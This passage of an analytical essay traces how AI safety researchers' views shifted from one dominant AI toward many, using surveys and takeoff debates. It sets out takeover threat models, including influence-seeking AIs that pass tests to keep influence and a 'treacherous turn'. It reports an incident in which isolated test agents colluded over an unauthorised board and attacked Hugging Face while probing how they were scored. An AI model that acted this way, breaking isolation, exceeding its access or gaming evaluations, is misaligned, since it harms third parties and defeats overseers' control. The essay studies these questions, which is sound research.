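A more recent argument looks even more like social science. In *Position*, a conference paper on "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI seizing power. In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI and later let it make their decisions. AI produces more of the culture that people consume, and governments run by AI become effective without citizens taking part. Each step may seem sensible to whoever takes it, but people end up with very little influence over any of these systems. Making each AI do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this.

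The argument is about many systems, since it assumes AI throughout the economy, culture and government. But it does not depend much on how those systems interact. Millions of copies of one company's model could displace people just as thoroughly as the products of a hundred competing companies.

The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference, and one of its six authors is Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES with Critch. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the paper and similar scenarios for using sociology, economics and political science "only superficially". He objects that in these scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and people who see what is happening never organise against it. He points out that expectations can change events on their own, as when customers who fear a bank will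 fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI might likewise produce mass movements and political conflict long before AI was powerful enough to justify the fear.

Jedlička and Dafoe both discuss an old saying that technology only opens a door. Jedlička uses it to argue that people decide whether to go through, while Dafoe answers that military and economic competition forces them to. They have read much of the same literature on technology and society, but Jedlička concludes that people will push back, and Dafoe doubts that they often can. If more sociologists who share Jedlička's view joined the field, they would probably add unions, voters and protesters to its scenarios before they added more AIs.

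### Which works assume many powerful AIs?

| Work | Competing people, companies or states | Many powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues (first version 2016) | Central | In the background, as workers |
| Dafoe's agenda (2018) | Central | Not required |
| Dafoe's essay (2020) | Central | One of three perspectives |
| Dafoe and colleagues (2020) | Included | Many systems, not always powerful ones |
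| Clifton's agenda | Included | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Included | Yes, possibly copies of one |

The two works by Clifton and by Kulveit and colleagues are the most clearly about many powerful AIs, but neither is a good example of a governance scholar or social scientist bringing their own discipline's view to alignment research. Competition between people matters most in the works Dafoe wrote alone or with Bostrom and Flynn.

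These publications also represent fewer new people than they might seem to. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who co-wrote the Cooperative AI paper, also co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues, as did Clifton and Jan Kulveit. A small group that publishes together can make a topic much more visible, but each member counts only once in the field's average view.

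## Did people already in the field change their minds?

Many people already in the field probably did change their minds. In an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, 69 per cent said they thought the founders' main scenario, a takeover by a single AI, was less likely than they had thought in their first year in the field. This is the best available evidence that individuals changed their views, and it suggests that the field's average probably didn't move only because new people joined. But the respondents' reasons might have been unrelated to the number of AI systems. Among three well-known researchers already in the field, Critch clearly turned towards many systems, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky changed other parts of their views much more than their forecasts of one dominant AI.

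### Five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, and to some independent researchers. Seventy-five replied (56 per cent).

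Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible.

| Scenario | What happens | Powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | An AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | One |
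| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence, and people die out or lose all control | Several or many |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and people permanently lose some control | Several or many |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | Any number |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Any number |

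The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other". (The medians don't add up to 100 because the median respondent can differ from one scenario to the next.) Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, the middle half of the estimates ran from 5 to 20 per cent, yet each scenario, including this one, received at least one estimate of 70 per cent or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (answers as certain as the odds of a fair dice).

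Each of the five scenarios had a mean probability of 15 to 18 per cent, so the two scenarios with several AIs together had about twice the probability of the scenario with one. This rough comparison is the closest anyone has come to measuring how many powerful AIs alignment researchers expect.

The respondents were assuming a catastrophe, so their answers still aren't a forecast of how many powerful AIs there will be. Suppose someone thinks that one dominant AI and many powerful AIs are equally likely, but that the first would end in catastrophe 10 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. She should then expect three-quarters of catastrophes to involve many AIs. Her answers would look like those of someone who thinks many AIs are more likely, when she only thinks they would be more dangerous.

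### What the 69 per cent says about newcomers

About 52 of the 75 respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario, assuming everybody answered the question about their first year. Another 60 people were invited but never replied. The share of everyone invited who had lowered their estimate would be about 38 per cent if none of those 60 had, and about 83 per cent if all of them had. Even 38 per cent would be a lot of people changing their minds in the same direction.

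Clarke and colleagues didn't publish the result by year of entry, the obvious way to test the composition hypothesis. But if no entrant had lowered their estimate, at least 69 per cent of the respondents would have to be incumbents. This seems unlikely, since several of the organisations on the mailing list, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened after 2015. If half the respondents were entrants, at least 38 per cent of those entrants must have lowered their estimates, even if every incumbent had too.

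Many entrants therefore probably believed more in the single-AI scenario when they arrived than they did by 2020. This makes sense if they had come to the field by reading *Superintelligence*, like the student Ahmed and colleagues imagined. Such a change counts against the simplest version of the composition hypothesis, in which newcomers brought the many-system framing with them and nobody changed their mind.

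But the question was only about the direction of the change. An economist who gave the single-AI scenario a 15 per cent chance when she arrived in 2017, and 10 per cent in 2020, is counted in the 69 per cent even though she never thought it the most likely scenario. If most entrants were like her and most incumbents had fallen from 60 per cent to 20, the composition hypothesis would be right that entrants arrived with different views but wrong that incumbents kept theirs. The published results can't distinguish this from a field in which everybody started at 60 per cent.

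### Other reasons for a lower estimate

Clarke and colleagues pointed out that people may have lowered their estimates for the single-AI scenario because they now thought other disasters more likely to happen first. They also noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined in 2013 might have given the single-AI scenario 60 per cent and everything else 40. By 2020 she has read about wars made worse by AI and about AIs that pursue easy-to-measure goals, and she gives each 20 per cent. She cuts the single-AI scenario to 40 per cent, but she may still be just as sure that one AI would win if nothing else went wrong first.

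That researcher changed her mind because of ideas she met after joining, so this is still within-person change. But she may not have changed her view of how many AIs to expect.

The scenario also combines three claims, that an AI becomes powerful quickly, that it outgrows every rival, and that it has hostile goals. Suppose someone gives the first a probability of 60 per cent, the second 80 per cent if the first is true, and the third 50 per cent if both are, which makes the whole scenario 24 per cent likely. If they become more hopeful about alignment and lower only the last figure to 30 per cent, the scenario falls to about 14 per cent, even though they are just as convinced that one AI will outgrow its rivals. The name may also have caused trouble, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios. Clarke and colleagues came to think that naming this one after the book was probably a mistake.

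In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that the main danger is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI or to many competing AIs. He points out that chimpanzees have very little say in the world even though no single human rules it. Someone who comes to agree with Carlsmith might move probability from the first scenario in the survey to the second without becoming more or less worried.

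Another weakness is that the answers rely on memory. A respondent who joined in 2019 had to remember what she thought a year earlier, while a founder might have had to remember what he thought 15 or more years earlier. Few people write down a probability in their first year, and those who now find the old arguments crude may exaggerate how firmly they once believed them. Others may assume that they always thought as they do now.

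People who had left the field didn't take part either. The 69 per cent is too low if some of them stopped believing in the single-AI scenario and left to work on something else, and too high if some still believed in it but left because the problem seemed hopeless.

### Who answered

The 2020 survey reached few people from MIRI, the institute most closely associated with the single-system framing. Only 1 of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked there, according to a comment by one of the survey's organisers on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a separate survey by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. In Bensinger's survey, the figure was 5 of 27.

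This could matter because MIRI's staff had unusual views. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be drastically lower because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was 80 per cent among MIRI staff and about 28 per cent among people who named another employer. If MIRI staff also held on to their belief in a single AI more than others did, a survey with more of them would have found fewer people lowering their estimates. But there may have been too few MIRI researchers to change the result much.

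The 2020 survey also left out OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the main places where machine-learning researchers were entering the field. It is therefore better evidence about strategy researchers and the older institutes than about the newcomers with the most experience training AI systems.

Some respondents may also have given answers that seemed more respectable than their real views. One person who remembered taking a survey like this in August 2020 commented on Bensinger's post that he had felt uneasy about giving 65 per cent to things he expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10 per cent. He gave his real estimates anyway, but others might not have, and by 2020 one AI rapidly conquering the world may have seemed like the embarrassing answer.

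### Differences between technical and policy researchers

The one published comparison by field is second-hand. Clarke and colleagues released only a short version of their results, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on the full paper. It reports that people who worked in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while people who worked on the technology were slightly more concerned about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. The post estimates the difference at something like 10 per cent against 15, but notes that the graphs were hard to read.

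A gap that small could hardly have changed the field's average by itself. If policy researchers' share of the field grew by 20 percentage points, a five-point gap between them and everybody else would move the average by one point. The gap also isn't relevant to the composition hypothesis, because it concerns war between countries and terrorists' use of AI, either of which can involve any number of AI systems.

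### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated the question about respondents' first year. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (May 2023) listed six surveys of AI experts in general but only two of safety and governance experts. Several later surveys of the field give some evidence of current views, but they don't show whether anybody has changed their mind about the number of AIs.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he met more opposition to these views than he had expected. Such a takeover could involve one system or many, so an expert could hold the traditional view and still have stopped framing the problem around a single AI.

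*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers AI experts more widely. Many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If some of them later join the field, they may form their first opinion about one AI or many after they arrive. In that case, they would neither have brought the many-system framing with them nor have changed their minds.

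The organisers of a 2026 meeting for people who work on existential risk polled its attendees that February. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. The poll distinguishes takeover by humans from takeover by AI, but does not distinguish scenarios by the number of AI systems. Its definition of AGI covers "an AI system (or collection of systems)", so respondents could give a date for AGI without considering how many systems it would involve.

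The meeting may also have included few people who study many systems. One commenter guessed that the circle it drew on accounted for about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five groups outside that circle, including MIRI's supporters, academic machine-learning researchers, and people who work on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. If MIRI's supporters and multi-agent researchers were scarce there, the poll would have missed some of the strongest supporters of both framings.

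A much larger study had a better method for observing changes of mind, though only over a short period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They rated competition between AI developers or states as one of the two most severe risks, level with dangerous AI capabilities. Here too, the competitors are not AIs. But using the same process for a question about the number of AIs would show which arguments changed people's answers, without relying on their memory of what they used to think.

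In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, an online poll from June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked whether worlds with many powers would "compete away" more than 90 per cent of the value that people could otherwise preserve. This question was closer to how many powers would be desirable than to how many to expect. One commenter thought the value would not be lost, since the competitors could have smart AIs negotiate for them. Another pointed to models of technology races in which rivals cut corners on safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves. A third, Dawn Drescher, mentioned in passing "the multipolar world we're steering towards", as if people no longer disputed that there would be many powers. But she was only one person, and she considered such a world much worse than one with a single power.

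### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Critch

The three incumbents' writings from the time don't rely on memory. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that one AI, perhaps built by a small team, could improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world would never catch up. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competitors, as they usually do in an economy. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still illustrates the danger with a story about one company's AI that escapes and defeats humanity.

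Yudkowsky's view of how many powerful AIs there would be hardly changed, and he argued that the number didn't matter much. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals and concluded that they would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Yudkowsky did change his mind about how many powerful AIs he wanted, from one to none. In the 2000s he hoped to build a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. By 2025 he wanted governments to stop everybody from building superintelligence. The reason he and Soares gave is that companies now grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to make an AI grown this way want what its makers intended.

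Bostrom's change is harder to pin down. In 2014 he explained how the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he considered a world in which private companies develop AGI under government regulation and people from many countries can buy shares in them. This would give more people a stake in the outcome but wouldn't require more AIs, because a million shareholders could own one company with one superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, who will otherwise die of old age or disease.

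Bostrom doesn't argue against his earlier forecast in either paper. He seems to have moved from studying how one AI might win to studying who should own advanced AI and when it should arrive. It isn't clear that the number of systems he studies has changed, and the new topics give no reason to think that he now expects many.

Critch moved the furthest towards many systems, but he started before most entrants arrived. In 2016, while he was at MIRI, whose agenda was mainly about a single agent, he published a proof that two programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even with limited computing power. In 2020, he and Krueger argued in ARCHES that a catastrophe could come from many AIs interacting with each other and with people, without any single AI being at fault. This clearly raised the number of AIs he studied. It also left room for him to expect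 more of them, but arguing that many AIs could cause a catastrophe is weaker than predicting that there will be many.

Critch and Krueger reasoned that many groups will demand a say over any AI powerful enough to threaten human existence, so a solution that lets only one group oversee it is unlikely to satisfy the rest. Critch's fellow graduate students had made a version of this argument years earlier, when he still resisted it. If they contributed to his later change of view, then people who never joined the field helped persuade someone already in it, and a count of the field's members would leave them out.

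## Did arguments and evidence justify the change?

The arguments against a single dominant AI justify less confidence in that outcome, but they don't show that there will be many powerful AIs. They also came from people who were already in the field. AI companies have since remained close to one another in capability, which is better evidence, but it came years after the main research agendas on multiple AI systems, so it can't have inspired them.

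### From a sudden jump to a single system

The founders' case for one dominant AI has four steps:

1. Discontinuity: one project's AI suddenly becomes far more capable.
2. Large lead: no rival has made the same jump yet.
3. Decisive strategic advantage: the lead is large enough to dominate everybody else.
4. One system that matters: the AI stops its rivals, so the future depends on its goals.

The speed of AI progress matters because the same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose a second project always trails the first by six months. If AI capability doubles every year, the first project's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the first project's AI is 64 times as capable.

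The later steps need their own assumptions. A large lead won't last if rivals can copy or steal the leader's methods. Superior intelligence may not be enough to dominate the world if armies and factories still take years to build. And an AI that could stop its rivals might leave them alone.

In Bostrom's version of the first step, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book, discusses this formula. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the AI starts to contribute more than its developers do, and from then on each improvement also increases the effort behind the next one. If the difficulty stays the same, growth becomes exponential. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to the AI's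 intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out and growth stays steady.

### What remains without the jump

By 2019, several people who worried about AI no longer assumed the argument's first step, a discontinuity in AI progress. Adamczewski argued that *Superintelligence* relied on this discontinuity for three of its claims: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and that there would probably be a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

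All three claims are weaker if progress is gradual. The leading AI would then have rivals close behind it, and developers could learn from the failures of less capable AIs. Some of those AIs might also try to deceive people and get caught, which would be a warning about stronger ones.

But people could still lose power to many competing AIs, as Carlsmith argued. A small gap between the best AI and the second best can prevent one AI from dominating the others, but whether people lose control depends on the gap between AIs and people. For example, if fifty companies each had an AI in charge, and the best was only 5 per cent more capable than the worst, none of the AIs could dominate the rest, but people might be unable to understand or overrule any of them.

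AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of the argument that applies to any number of AIs. In this version, people build AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the AIs competent enough to achieve them, so AIs end up controlling most of the future.

The version without a jump had gaps, however. Adamczewski noted that it had generally been set out in less detail than the early arguments, and that Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the resulting harm would count as an existential risk. Its supporters also had to explain why people wouldn't fix the problem while AIs were still weak.

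Adamczewski also discussed dangers that don't depend on misaligned AI or on a discontinuity, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that wears away human values. In practice, some of these may depend on people expecting a discontinuity, since countries have more reason to race if they think the first to build advanced AI will gain a permanent advantage.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

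*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the first two steps in 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

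The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to create rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the technology long before almost anybody else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, could do without that community.

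Hanson then argued that the best competitor tends to pull further ahead if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead tends to be smaller if competitors can learn about each other's work, share technical standards or need each other's products. Hanson pointed out that one form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry had much less unequal results. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become "leakier".

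Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list but added others, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output helps it improve further. Engelbart's team could build a better computer mouse but its members still had the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself becomes a better designer. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

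They agreed on most of what determines the size of a lead and disagreed mainly about how strong one kind of feedback would be. No AI in 2008 was capable enough to settle the disagreement.

### Grace, Christiano and Drexler

Grace questioned Bostrom's crossover point in October 2014, during the LessWrong reading group. If more effort leads to much faster progress, technologies should improve faster when they get more funding. According to Brundage, Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding and progress. This casts doubt on the idea that an AI will speed up its own progress simply by adding effort, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI's work on itself may be more effective than money.

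AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped to found, also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reports that those jumps usually occurred where basic physical facts made them likely, and adds three examples. Guns improved gradually because many people worked on them and the early ones were already somewhat useful. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between flying and not flying. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction needs many breakthroughs at once. Many people are working on AI, so a jump like the one in flight is less likely, unless intelligence also has a threshold.

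Christiano argued in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would probably transform the world gradually rather than in a sudden jump. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Its central argument is that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. The world would therefore already have changed dramatically by the time anybody built an AI that could take it over.

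He also gave a financial reason why the leader would not be alone. If a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform it, because that earlier project would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build nuclear reactors. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so they are weak evidence of what a nearly human AI could do. Companies will be trying to make their AIs useful, so he expected even AIs slightly less capable than humans to be worth a lot. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

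In a second post, *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) explained how gradual progress could still end in disaster. He said the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong.

The first half of the post is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning can more easily help police reduce reported crime than actual crime, and the easiest way to reduce reported crime may be to suppress complaints. If the same thing happens in companies, law-making and investment, people may gradually lose the ability to steer society, without a clear moment when everybody realises what has gone wrong.

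In the second half, training produces some AIs that seek influence. They do well in tests, because passing tests is a good way to gain influence, so developers can't easily remove them. The AIs keep making themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes society vulnerable. Then many automated systems fail at about the same time and people can't recover control. Christiano also suggested that people might not fix the problem earlier because, if they handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

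These two stories closely match the two scenarios with several or many AIs in the 2020 survey. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on having many AIs. He wrote that influence-seeking would be a concern whether the reasoning happened in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. He also conceded that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems could occur inside a single AI lab, and he would then expect something closer to the picture he had rejected.

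One commenter described a way for many AIs to become one. AIs might be able to merge their goals and copy each other, and so avoid the coordination problems that limit the size of human companies. A country that let its AI-run companies merge would then outcompete countries that didn't. One AI might end up running that country's whole economy, and could eventually gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Christiano thought this could make his scenarios worse without changing their broad outline, but it makes a large difference to how many AIs we should expect.

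Drexler argued in a 2019 report on AI services that AI can speed up AI research without any single AI improving itself. Developers already use software to write code, prepare data and test models. They can automate more of these tasks one at a time, and each step will make the next AI cheaper to develop. The feedback loop that worried Yudkowsky would then run through a whole industry. This weakens the case for expecting one self-improving AI, but a single company could still dominate by running all the services.

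### Fast progress without a jump

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people in the field no longer used Bostrom's arguments and seemed to have replaced them with arguments like Christiano's. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the change was smaller. Both sides still expected very rapid progress once AI reached the human level, and disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. On this account, researchers became less confident of a sudden jump but kept their basic assumptions.

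Continuous progress can still be fast enough to leave one AI far ahead, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Whether it does depends on how long the leader's head start is compared with how long the whole transition takes.

Tom Davidson's model of AI progress can give a rough idea of the numbers. It predicts that AIs will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Davidson himself gave about a 10 per cent chance that the transition for mental work would take less than three months, though he called this figure especially uncertain. If progress is even throughout, a rival's position when the leader reaches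 100 per cent would be:

| Rival's delay | Three-year transition | Three-month transition |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 96% of jobs | 57% of jobs |
| Six months | 87% of jobs | Still at 20% or below |

A seven-week delay hardly matters in the slow case, but in the fast case it means that the leader's AI can do everything while its rival's can do little more than half of that. Neither case has a sudden jump, so dropping the assumption of one is not enough to show that there will be several equally powerful AIs.

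Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* did not persuade Yudkowsky. In September 2021, he went through it section by section and rejected its main inference, that an AI with nearly all of another AI's technology would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions.

He made a similar point about nuclear reactions. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to almost nothing over 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the thousand will become about 22 million. A tiny, continuous change in the reactor makes an enormous difference to the outcome. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could work the same way, so that an AI that was mediocre at it might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

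He also doubted that the economy would give any warning. He expected regulations to stop early AIs from building houses or selling new medicines, and growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules killed everybody. He thought people would still die in the end even if an earlier AI doubled the world economy first.

Yudkowsky and Christiano drew different conclusions from the same decade of AI progress. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and later AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, showed how one team could suddenly break a trend. He said reality had so far turned out to be even further from Hanson's expectations than his own had been. Christiano thought progress was normally gradual in any field with a lot of money and people, and that AI was becoming such a field. The evidence available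 by 2021 could support either view, depending on which examples seemed most relevant.

### Why the argument took ten years to spread

Anyone in the field could have read Hanson's case long before it became popular. The Alignment Forum's entry on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the original debate in 2008, a live one in 2011, a free e-book in 2013 and another post by Hanson in 2014. Yudkowsky's own institute published the e-book. If the argument was good enough to change people's minds, it is odd that it had so little effect until about 2018.

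Some readers outside the field had taken the possibility of many powerful AIs seriously much earlier. A post on the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way. In a July 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the blog Bayesian Investor (2014) complained that writers on AI risk paid too little attention to worlds with several powerful AIs. The review asked how humans could bargain for a habitable niche if many AIs had unfriendly values, a question close to those in later research agendas on many AI systems.

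The argument stayed much the same while its audience changed. This favours the explanation that the shift came from new people, who may have found the argument more convincing.

But *What failure looks like* changed the argument in one important respect, because it explained how gradual progress among many AIs could also end in catastrophe. The Econlib post also expressed surprise that Hanson thought superintelligence was plausible at all, and somebody who found it implausible had little reason to join a field that studied its dangers. People in the field, meanwhile, may have felt that they couldn't accept Hanson's objections without giving up the main reason for their work. After *What failure looks like*, they could accept the objections and keep that reason. Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were novel, but few people had put them together so clearly. A new combination of old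 arguments could have persuaded the same people Hanson had failed to persuade.

Hanson, Drexler, Grace and Christiano had all been writing about advanced AI before 2015. Newcomers could have made these arguments more popular, but they didn't bring them into the field. Many people also seem to have changed their minds after they joined, judging by the 69 per cent in the 2020 survey.

Old forum posts could show which explanation is better. A researcher could look for LessWrong users who discussed Hanson's case in 2008 and were still writing about AI in 2019. If most of them had accepted it, and cited Christiano's posts when explaining why, then the new argument probably mattered more than the new audience. If they had kept their views while newer users favoured gradual progress, that would support the composition hypothesis.

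The timing is clearer for evidence from real AI systems. Dafoe's governance agenda came out in 2018, Drexler's report in 2019, and ARCHES and the Cooperative AI paper in 2020. ChatGPT, which set off the public race between language-model developers, came out in November 2022. Seeing several companies release equally good language models therefore can't have led people to write those agendas. The respondents to the August 2020 survey couldn't have seen this either.

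The later evidence may have kept the work going. In 2020, anyone proposing to study how powerful AIs from rival companies would treat each other had to ask readers to imagine those AIs. By 2025, Hammond and colleagues could point to agents that people were already using, which would have made it much easier for a student choosing a research topic to believe that the problem was real.

### How close the developers are

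Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead in AI capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. In October 2025, the institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall.

So far, nobody has had the large lead described in the second step of the founders' argument. Several of Hanson's factors help explain this. The leading companies build similar kinds of models, hire each other's staff and publish at least some of their research. Open-weight models spread what their developers have learned further.

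A ranking like this covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep a better one to itself. It also shows only that a few companies are close together, not that there will be many independent powers. The open-model lag is more relevant to that question, because anybody with enough computers can run a downloaded model. But if progress became much faster, even three months could be a large gap.

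The main difficulty is that Yudkowsky's argument also allows for a close race at this stage. He expected one AI to pull away after it crossed a threshold, and several companies could be close together before then. Suppose somebody thought in 2020 that one dominant AI and several powerful AIs were equally likely. She might have given a race this close a 90 per cent chance if there were going to be several, and a 60 per cent chance if there was going to be one. Seeing the race should then raise her probability of several from 50 to 60 per cent, which is a reasonable but small change. These figures are invented, and somebody who had expected one company to be far ahead by now should change her mind much more.

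### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

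This is good evidence for studying many systems, because a test of one agent at a time could not have shown how hundreds would share information and work together. It is also an example of the collusion that Hammond and colleagues had warned about the year before.

It is much weaker evidence about how many independent AIs to expect, because all 1,200 agents belonged to one developer. The same thing could happen if a single company had beaten all its competitors and ran many copies of its AI. Such a group of agents could even help one developer dominate, if the group could do things that no single agent could.

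The agents weren't acting entirely as one system, though. About 500 of them didn't join in, so anyone trying to work out how the attack spread would have to look at individual agents.

### If AI does the research

The best reason to expect a larger lead is that AI has started to do more of the work of developing AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

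If these claims are right, the feedback that Yudkowsky called recursivity is becoming stronger. A company with a better AI can use it to develop the next one sooner, and its rivals can't use that AI if the company doesn't release it. Less information would leak as well, because an AI that does research can't leave and take what it has learned to a competitor. Both changes would make it easier for one developer to pull ahead.

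However, the companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI can also lead many research projects without speeding up progress much, if the remaining human work or a shortage of computer chips limits the pace.

Two rival companies also reported this kind of progress in the same month. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement was starting to happen "across the industry". If all the leading companies speed up together, none gains time on the others. But as progress became faster, the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability, as in the example of the two projects six months apart. A leader could therefore be far ahead in capability while its rivals were only weeks behind.

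Epoch's figures go up to June 2026, before Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements, so they can't show whether automated research has begun to change the race. If it has, one company should start to hold the lead for much longer than seven weeks, or the capability gap between first and second place should grow.

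## Did funders reward many-system work?

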